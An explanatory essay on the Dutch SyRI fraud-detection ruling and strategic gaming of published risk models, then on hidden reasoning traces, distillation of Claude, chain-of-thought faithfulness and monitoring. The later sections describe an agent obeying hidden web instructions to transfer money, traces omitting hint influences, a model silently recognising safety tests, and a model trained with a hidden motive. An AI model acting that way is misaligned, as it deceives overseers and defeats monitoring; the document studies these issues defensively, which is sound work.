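A coalition of civil society groups, including Privacy First and the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the State, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They described SyRI as a dragnet that secretly sorted citizens into risk profiles. They also argued that it stigmatised poor districts, because searching only those districts turns up more irregularities there, which confirms their reputation. They asked the court to strike down the legislation and order the State to disclose the risk models from two projects.

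The State replied that SyRI was much simpler than its critics believed. It used a simple decision tree to look for contradictions between facts that the authorities already held. For example, someone might receive social assistance as a single person but a healthcare allowance as a married person. The labour inspectorate had validated the model, and officials had to investigate any contradiction before making a decision with legal consequences.

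The State did not disclose the model or its indicators, on the grounds that citizens could then adjust their conduct. It also gave the judges no other information to verify its description. The risk of gaming explains why a government might not publish a risk model, but it is a poor reason to withhold the model from judges. In ordinary civil cases the other side normally sees whatever the judges see, so the State would have needed a confidential procedure. Without one, it was asking the court to accept that SyRI was harmless without being able to check.

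### What the court decided

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate purpose. The court accepted much of the State's case. The claimants had not disputed the State's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The court agreed that the government should use new technology against this fraud, and it did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves.

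SyRI failed in court because its legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The legislation did not disclose which facts could indicate fraud or how the model worked. The judges found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, or how those without a report could know that the authorities had used their data properly.

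The secrecy also prevented anyone from checking for discrimination. Given the amount of data and the use of risk profiles, the court saw a real risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for instance against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. The analysts' check for mistakes was not enough to remove this risk, because how they made the final selection was also secret. No independent body reviewed a whole project in advance. Each agency assessed only whether its own data were necessary, although the intrusion came from combining the agencies' data.

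The ruling does not require governments to publish their fraud models. The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of legal safeguards to compensate for it. They also refused to order the State to disclose the two models, and referred the claimants to a separate procedure in the administrative courts. A secret model could therefore be lawful if someone independent could examine it.

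The Hague District Court held that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, but did not decide whether issuing one counted as an automated decision under data protection law. It also did not rule on whether SyRI broke specific provisions of that law.

Another open question was whether the legislation was foreseeable enough. Article 8 requires a law to be clear enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, which is what the State wanted to prevent. The two positions can be reconciled by separating the rules on benefits from the methods of enforcing them. Claimants must be able to know that they have to report a partner who moves in, but that doesn't mean they must know which records the authorities will compare to check whether they did.

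The court recorded the State's argument about gaming without examining whether disclosure would really have helped people commit fraud.

### When people adapt to a published rule

The theory of strategic classification deals with this problem. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between two players. "Jury" designs a classifier, and "Contestant", who knows the classifier, can change their features at a cost before Jury classifies them. Jury wants to classify Contestant correctly according to the original features. Contestant makes a change only if

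gain from the better decision > cost of the change.

In a hypothetical case, a couple live together but claim benefits as two single people, using an empty flat as the second address. This gets them an extra €4,800 a year. If the benefits agency investigates, it always discovers the fraud, takes back the money and fines them €2,000.

The agency can look for two signs that a flat is empty. One is low water use, which the couple could hide by leaving a tap running, at a cost of about €80 a year. The other is that nobody pays rent or a mortgage on the flat, which they could hide only by paying someone €7,200 a year in rent. Under Rule A, the agency investigates claims with both signs. Under Rule B, it investigates every claim without housing payments, whatever the water use.

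If the rule is secret and the couple think they have a 10% chance of being caught, fraud seems to be worth 0.9 × €4,800 − 0.1 × €2,000 = €4,120. The table compares this with their options once they know the rule.

| What the couple do | Rule secret (expected) | Rule A published | Rule B published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare that they live together | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Carry on without a disguise | €4,120 | −€2,000 | −€2,000 |
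| Carry on and run the tap | | €4,720 | −€2,080 |
| Carry on and pay rent | | −€2,400 | −€2,400 |

If the agency publishes rule A, the couple can evade it by running the tap and keep almost all of the money. But if it publishes rule B, their best choice is to declare that they live together, as the agency wants. If the agency kept rule B secret, it would catch the couple after they had committed the fraud, whereas publishing the rule would deter them from committing it.

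Rule B has a drawback, however. Suppose the agency receives 1,000 claims from people who say they live alone. Fifty are from such couples, all of whom show both signs. Five honest claimants also show both signs, perhaps because they are in hospital and own their flats outright. Another 60 honest claimants use a normal amount of water but live rent-free in a relative's flat.

| Rule | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged |
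|---|---|---|
| A, secret | 50 | 5 |
| A, published | 0 | 5 |
| B, secret | 50 | 65 |
| B, published | 0, because the couples stop | 65 |

The agency gives up a useful feature because people can fake it, so it makes more mistakes about honest claimants. Adversarial training had the same effect on the mask detector, which learned to rely less on shiny skin.

The two published rules also produce the same statistics, because under both the agency investigates only honest people. But fraud continues undetected under rule A, whereas it has stopped under rule B. An agency that judged its model by the number of frauds caught could not distinguish these outcomes, and might abandon rule B while it was working.

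Another remedy is to keep a feature but set a stricter threshold, allowing for the amount that people can afford to fake. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to design near-optimal classifiers for a broad class of costs. In the simplest case, where every unit costs the same, the threshold has to move by

gain ÷ cost per unit.

Water costs about €2 per cubic metre, so the couple could buy up to 2,400 cubic metres a year, roughly what 50 people use, before the fraud stopped being profitable. A water threshold high enough to stop them would therefore flag every honest person who lives alone. A rent threshold would only have to be €400 a month, since paying that much would use up the whole gain, but it would still flag honest tenants with very low rents.

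This depends on the true cost of faking. If a friend signs the lease and hands the rent back in cash, rule B becomes as easy to beat as rule A. An agency should prefer records from organisations with no interest in the result, such as a bank or a large employer, and ask investigators how fraudsters might get round them.

Secrecy can also cause mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues showed in 2021 that a hidden classifier can be less accurate than a published one. If a designer sets a strict threshold because they expect people to adapt to it, people who deserve to pass may fall short because they cannot see it. In the example, a claimant living rent-free could clear this up by sending a letter from the relative who owns the flat, but only if they know that the agency looks at housing payments.

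### How strong the gaming argument was for SyRI

The State's description of SyRI weakens its case for secrecy. If the system mainly looked for contradictions between official records, a person who learned about one could remove it by correcting the false record, which is what the authorities want. They could also make all the records contain the same false information, but this is harder than running a tap to inflate recorded water use.

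The government had already published some indicators while the legislation was being prepared. One was a bank account that the tax authority knew about but the social services did not. A claimant who reads this can declare the account or move the money into cash. Another was a person renting several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. That pattern is easier to disguise, because a friend can register some of the vehicles.

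The State had more reason to protect the points and the cut-off than the list of contradictions. SyRI gave more points for rarer indicators, so a full table of points would have shown which combinations of suspicious behaviour stayed just below the cut-off. But the State withheld everything, and The Hague District Court could not tell which parts needed secrecy.

### What a government can disclose instead

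A government that has good reason to protect its weights and cut-off can still disclose other things.

| Disclosure | What SyRI offered | What it lets people check | What a fraudster learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of data | A list of 17 | Whether the authorities need each kind | Very little if the categories are broad |
| Tests for error and bias | Nothing | How often the model is wrong, and about whom | Almost nothing |
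| Reasons in an individual case | No automatic notice of a risk report | Whether the facts about them are correct | One or two indicators |
| Inspection by a court or regulator | General supervision, but no model for the court | Whether the model matches the official description | Nothing, unless it leaks |

A list of data categories is the least useful of these by itself. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data outside SyRI's list, so residents could learn almost nothing from it about what the authorities would do. A shorter list for each project, with a reason for each category, would have been more informative.

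Tests for error and bias give the public much more information with very little risk. The invented agency could report that rule B flags 65 honest claims in 1,000 and how many of those claims come from young people or immigrants. Proper testing would require investigating some claims at random, because checking only the claims a model selects cannot reveal the fraud it misses. If the agency used rule A and checked 20 of the 1,000 claims at random, it would find one of the couples on average, even if all the couples ran their taps.

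*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as a factor the theory has neglected. But with a fine of only €2,000, the agency would have to check about 69% of claims at random to make running the tap unprofitable. Random checks are therefore better for measuring how much fraud the model misses than for stopping it.

Telling people why they were flagged reveals more about the model, but it is also what they most need. A claimant who is told "Your flat used almost no water last year" can show that they were in hospital. A fraud ring could collect such reasons, as it could collect explanations from a lender, but for each one it would have to file a benefit claim in a real person's name and face an investigation. The agency can also withhold the reason until the investigation is over, so that nobody is warned in time to destroy evidence.

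*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds that when people know only roughly which classifier they face, releasing some true information about it can improve its accuracy, even though this also makes manipulation easier. For instance, the benefits agency could tell claimants that a letter from the owner will settle a question about rent, without mentioning water use.

As in the example of the auditor at the airport gate, only inspection can show whether the other disclosures are true. Inspection would also have answered the court's main objection without revealing anything to fraudsters.

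### France publishes its model

France has gone further than partial disclosure. Its national family benefits fund, Cnaf, uses household risk scores to help decide whose benefits to check. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that is suing the fund, says that Cnaf first refused to release the code it was using, then published the current version on 15 January 2026.

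The release included the coefficients, so people can now copy the model without probing it. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief to France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, complains that five days later Cnaf was still defending secrecy in court and did not mention the publication. The group asked for the previous model on 28 January and had not received it when it submitted the brief.

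Cnaf's new openness makes it possible to study gaming with real data. One feature that recipients can easily control is whether they report that an income figure in their declaration is too high. According to minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee from October 2025, a household that reports this in at least two quarterly declarations, by €150 each time, becomes 2.9 times as likely to fall into the group targeted for checks. Such reports are rare and usually wrong, according to the same minutes.

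Anyone who reads the published model now has a reason not to make these reports. That would discourage false reports, but a household whose income really is lower might also stay silent and receive less than it is owed. If Cnaf compared the number of correct and incorrect reports before and after January 2026, it would have better evidence about gaming than the Dutch State gave the court. A household that lowers its score can still be checked, because Cnaf's *Note explicative datamining* lists inconsistencies in the records as a separate reason for selecting a file.

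The French case also shows that evidence of indirect discrimination can come from outcome statistics, which can be published without revealing a model's weights. The claimants used an internal Cnaf study that compared the households with the highest 5% of scores with all recipients. People on several benefits, including those for low earners and for families with disabled children, were overrepresented among the high scorers. The claimants filed this evidence in December 2025, before the code was public. Cnaf answers that its scoring tends by design to select more low-income households.

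To prove direct discrimination, by contrast, the claimants have to show that a protected characteristic itself raises the score. They need to know which variables the system uses and at least whether each one raises or lowers the score. A regulator with confidential access could also check this, but the claimants would then have to trust its answer.

### Whether a person really decides

The brief also addresses whether a risk score is an automated decision, a question the Dutch judges left open. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. La Quadrature du Net argues that the same reasoning covers Cnaf. Inspectors do not see the scores, but they receive the files in order of score and check nearly all of the top 1%.

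Cnaf's ethics committee had warned in November 2025 that a court might classify the process as automated, even with a person involved, if the score determines the result. It also expected a debate about replacing targeted checks with random ones. If the claimants are right, people whom the model selects could rely on the protections for automated decisions, unless national law restricts those protections. They include the kind of explanation that CK won from Dun & Bradstreet.

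The same distinction matters in Britain. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many benefit claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. The Department for Work and Pensions gave no figures, replying in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that identifies claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, because a review of whether a claim is correct is not yet a fraud investigation.

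Since 5 February 2026, UK data protection law has given people the right to information about significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and the right to contest them. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences the result. If the reviewers' involvement is meaningful, these rules allow the department to withhold the model's reasons from a claimant without arguing that disclosure would lead to gaming.

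## Language-model reasoning shown to developers and withheld from users

Engineers have to calculate the reasons for a credit score or a fraud flag from the model that produced it. Newer language models, called reasoning models, write a long passage of what looks like reasoning before each answer. Developers call this passage a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Given a suspicious email, such a model might write that the sender's address doesn't belong to the bank and that the message demands payment within an hour, and then answer "scam".

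A reasoning trace seems to be a ready-made explanation because it addresses the case at hand in plain words. The model also writes it before the answer, so it can influence the answer, unlike an explanation added afterwards.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, explains why a trace can be part of the computation. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row for each token. For longer calculations, it has to write intermediate results into the trace and read them back. On easier tasks the model doesn't need the trace, and any working it writes is only a habit from training.

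Developers usually reward a reasoning model for correct final answers and don't grade the trace. Training therefore shapes the trace to help produce the answer, and it may not give a reader a complete account of how the model reached that answer.

### What developers let users see

When OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary written by a model instead of the raw reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives several reasons. The company wanted to monitor the trace, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating a user. Monitoring would work only if OpenAI did not train the trace to follow company policy or please users, and it did not want users to read the unfiltered result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. OpenAI admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages,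 and said it partly made up for them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

In the same announcement, OpenAI credits reasoning with making the model harder to attack. It had trained o1 to work through its safety rules in the trace before answering. On jailbreaks and other difficult harmful prompts, o1-preview answered safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning. The two models differed in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole improvement. But developers have another reason to hide a trace that works through safety rules, because it could show an attacker which rule stopped a request and how close the request came to passing.

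Customers pay for the hidden text anyway. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found this frustrating.

Anthropic at first showed more of its models' reasoning than OpenAI did, but has since reduced what it shows. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide from 2025, says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full trace, while a separate model summarised the traces of its successors. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the newer Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return no trace, and return a summary only if the customer asks for one. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that OpenAI treats models it runs itself differently from models that customers can download.

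| Model | What a customer can see |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | The full trace |
| Claude 4 models | A summary, or the full trace in rare cases through the sales team |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nothing by default, a summary on request |
| OpenAI's o1 | A summary |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with downloadable weights | The full trace |

A company that publishes a model's weights could hardly hide the trace, since anyone who runs the model can read everything it generates.

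### Why a full trace makes a model easier to copy

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. When a competitor does it without permission, it is a form of model extraction, although the competitor wants the model's abilities and doesn't need a copy that gives identical answers.

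Suppose the stronger model multiplies 17 by 24. If the competitor sees only the answer, 408, the new model has to learn a method without being shown one. A trace might also show that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. The competitor can then train the new model to imitate each step.

A reasoning trace also gives the new model far more to learn from than an answer does, because the model can learn to predict every token. The answer to a multiple-choice question with four options contains at most two bits of information. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models on such questions, and their median trace lengths ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. Similarly, gradients gave people copying an image classifier far more to learn from than its labels did.

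### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through a total of more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
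| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, and later Claude's reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Hiding the traces had not prevented DeepSeek's method, because Claude could still write a substitute.

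The substitute may be nearly as good for distillation, which only needs worked solutions that lead to correct answers, even if the original model reached its answers another way. Copying a lender's model, by contrast, requires faithful explanations, because a false one would put the decision boundary in the wrong place. MiniMax, which accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges, seems to have found Claude's ordinary outputs valuable enough.

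Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The accusations are specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and its post includes no reply from the three companies. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, since it cited the campaigns in support of chip export restrictions it already favoured.

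Anthropic describes four countermeasures. Classifiers search its traffic for patterns of distillation, including prompts meant to draw out reasoning. The company shares technical details of the attacks with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It has tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that the campaigns had exploited most. It is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training another model without making them worse for customers.

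Limits on individual accounts would have done little to stop the copying. The exchanges averaged roughly 700 per account, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the copying with unrelated requests. A single prompt asking for complete and transparent reasoning looks like one from an ordinary analyst. Anthropic could recognise the copying only because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts.

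Distillation may also remove other layers of protection. Anthropic argues that a model copied this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons. People outside the company therefore have some reason to care about distillation, which otherwise mainly harms its business.

### Whether the trace is a true explanation

Young tested whether traces mention what influenced the answer. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. It then answered each question six more times, each time with a different hint pointing to the same wrong answer. There were 41,832 runs across all models. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the trace acknowledged it.

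Five of the hints were written statements, and they changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning trace for each changed answer. A second method searched for telltale words such as "professor", then gave the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
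| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags on the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two columns differ most for the professor hint, probably because the word search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the trace relied on it. A trace can mention the professor and then give a scientific argument for the wrong answer, which leaves the reader thinking that the argument determined the answer.

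Rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, according to Claude. Larger models were not reliably better.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. An earlier study by Anthropic researchers put DeepSeek-R1 at 39%, whereas Young measured 74.8%. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently.

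Some of the switches may also have been accidental. Young's sixth hint only rearranged the options so that the wrong answer came first, and 186 answers switched to it. If 186 of the 650 switches under the "earlier conversation" hint were also accidents with nothing to acknowledge, the acknowledgement rate for that hint would be about 50% instead of 35.5%, and traces would still have left out a real influence about half the time.

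An explanation with such gaps can mislead a person who relies on it. Suppose a lender's file contains a note that a senior colleague considers the applicant a bad risk. A reasoning model might recommend refusal because of the note but write a trace that mentions only income and debts. The lender would check those figures, find them correct, and never discuss the note.

The answer alone reveals much less than the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) used the same runs to search the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint. Among 10,506 cases where the answer followed a hint, these words appeared only in the trace in 55.4%, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

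None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B contained words such as "source" or "evaluation", although 93% of the traces did. The models were instructed to select exactly one option, so the answers had little need to cover anything else. Longer texts are also more likely to contain such words by chance. The gap would probably be smaller if a user asked for reasons, but these results do not support the idea that the answer gives users everything that matters in the trace.

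### Keeping traces readable

An incomplete trace can still be useful as a layer of defence. If a web page contains hidden instructions to an AI agent, the agent's trace may include "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", an example from Korbak and colleagues. A monitor that reads this can stop the payment. If the instructions don't appear in the trace, the monitor misses the attack and other layers have to catch it.

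Korbak and colleagues want developers to preserve reasoning traces as a source of information while they can. Several ordinary decisions could make the traces less useful. Training them to be short, polite or free of offensive content could make them less accurate about how the model reaches its decisions. Much more training on final answers alone could let traces drift away from ordinary language. New model designs might also carry out long calculations without producing a written trace.

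The position paper recommends that developers measure how readable and informative their models' traces are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. For example, if a new training method made the traces much less informative, a developer might go back to an earlier version.

Developers may also be able to improve traces. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its trace makes its output easier to predict. They have the model attempt the same question several times and compare how likely each output is given its own trace with how likely it is on average across all the traces. For an output of a single token, the reward is

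log(probability given its own trace ÷ average probability given all the traces).

Suppose there are four traces, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer were equally likely after every trace, the reward would be zero, because its own trace would be no more useful for predicting it than any other.

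Anwar and colleagues tested this on a version of gpt-oss-120B that they had trained to write shorter traces. Shortening had lowered the traces' score for completeness and clarity on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered only about 24% of the loss on competition mathematics. A language model assigned the scores, so they are direct evidence that the traces became easier for a model to follow, but only indirect evidence that they became truer.

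Newer models may be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's traces less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

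### Translating internal activity into text

If more of a model's work happens outside the reasoning trace, a developer can look at the model's activations. The probe in Anthropic's classifier cascade reduces activations to one score, while a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes them in sentences.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for putting a model's activations into words. Researchers give the activations to a second copy of the model, which writes a description of them. A third copy tries to recreate the original activations from that description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the recreated activations are close to the originals.

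In a simplified example, the model's activations while it writes a poem might be just three numbers, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. The third copy recreates 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 from the description "a poem", a distance of 0.61 from the original. It recreates 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 from "planning to end the line with 'rabbit'", a distance of 0.14. Training therefore favours the second description.

The training tests truth only indirectly, because it rewards descriptions that contain enough information to rebuild the activations, and these can still include false statements. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, though the descriptions became more informative as it went on. Some descriptions mention phrases that never appeared in the conversation.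 Researchers can catch those by rereading the conversation, but they have no such record for checking claims about the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

The descriptions have nevertheless revealed information missing from the traces. In a safety test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the descriptions contained signs that Claude had recognised the situation as a test, although Claude never mentioned this in its written reasoning. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems, but below 1% in real conversations. A tool that simply tended to write about tests would have done so in real conversations too, so the low figure there is reassuring about the tool.

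Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

The compute required is another obstacle. The tool writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so at 200 tokens each, describing a trace of 2,000 tokens would take 400,000. Anthropic could use it sparingly, for example on exchanges already flagged by a probe that needs little compute. The tool's descriptions would give the staff reviewing those exchanges something to read, unlike the probe's thousands of unnamed numbers.

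Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying methods that inspect activations directly is more urgent because written reasoning may come to reveal less. Text descriptions of activations can be false and take a lot of compute to produce, so they are better suited to supporting other methods than to serving as the main one. A monitor that reads activations can catch something the trace omits, which makes it different in kind from one that reads the trace. But the copy that writes the descriptions starts out as the same model, so it may share some of that model's blind spots.

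### Who benefits from two tiers

Developers now have access to a model's reasoning trace, its activations and sometimes a translation of them, while everyone else gets the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. This benefits developers because it makes the model harder to distill and preserves evidence they can use to monitor it.

OpenAI's argument that hiding the trace protects its value for monitoring is plausible but incomplete. A developer could publish traces and still decide not to train them to look good. Korbak and colleagues think this would be difficult, because a company whose customers can read every trace faces legal and reputational pressure to clean them up. But users who can see traces can also report problems in them. The paper makes no recommendation on whether to show traces to users.

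The public justification for secrecy also depends on the company leaving the hidden trace alone, which secrecy prevents outsiders from checking unless developers publish the measurements that Korbak and colleagues ask for.

The arrangement is worst for an organisation that has to justify its decisions to others. If the lender in the earlier example uses a model that hides its trace, it learns about an influence such as the colleague's note only if the trace acknowledges the note and the summary keeps that acknowledgement. At Claude's figure of 53.9% for deference to an expert, and assuming that the summary keeps nine acknowledgements in ten, the lender would learn about the note less than half the time. Yet the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires the lender to explain to a refused applicant the principles it actually applied.

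The summary can also change without the underlying model changing. AWS's guide to using Claude, *Extended thinking*, warns that the instructions given to the summarising model may change. A lender would therefore need to keep checking the summaries.

The lender can do part of this without seeing any traces. It could add notes like the colleague's to test applications, see which recommendations change, and count how often the summary mentions the note. This would measure the two steps together, so if the summary left out the note, the lender would not know whether the trace had too. But it would know not to use the summary as its explanation.

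An outside auditor needs the raw traces to find which step failed. The developer could provide them under a duty of confidentiality, as the airport did with its weights and thresholds. A few thousand traces from test cases would be far less useful for distillation than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic has made an exception before, by offering full traces to some Claude 4 customers.

A sealed record that could be used in disputes about a particular decision may already exist. Anthropic returns the reasoning trace to business customers in encrypted form so that they can send it back with the next message. A lender could keep the encrypted trace with the applicant's file, and a court could later ask Anthropic to decrypt it. Anthropic would have to keep the keys for as long as applicants can bring a claim, and even a genuine trace can leave out the real reason for the decision.
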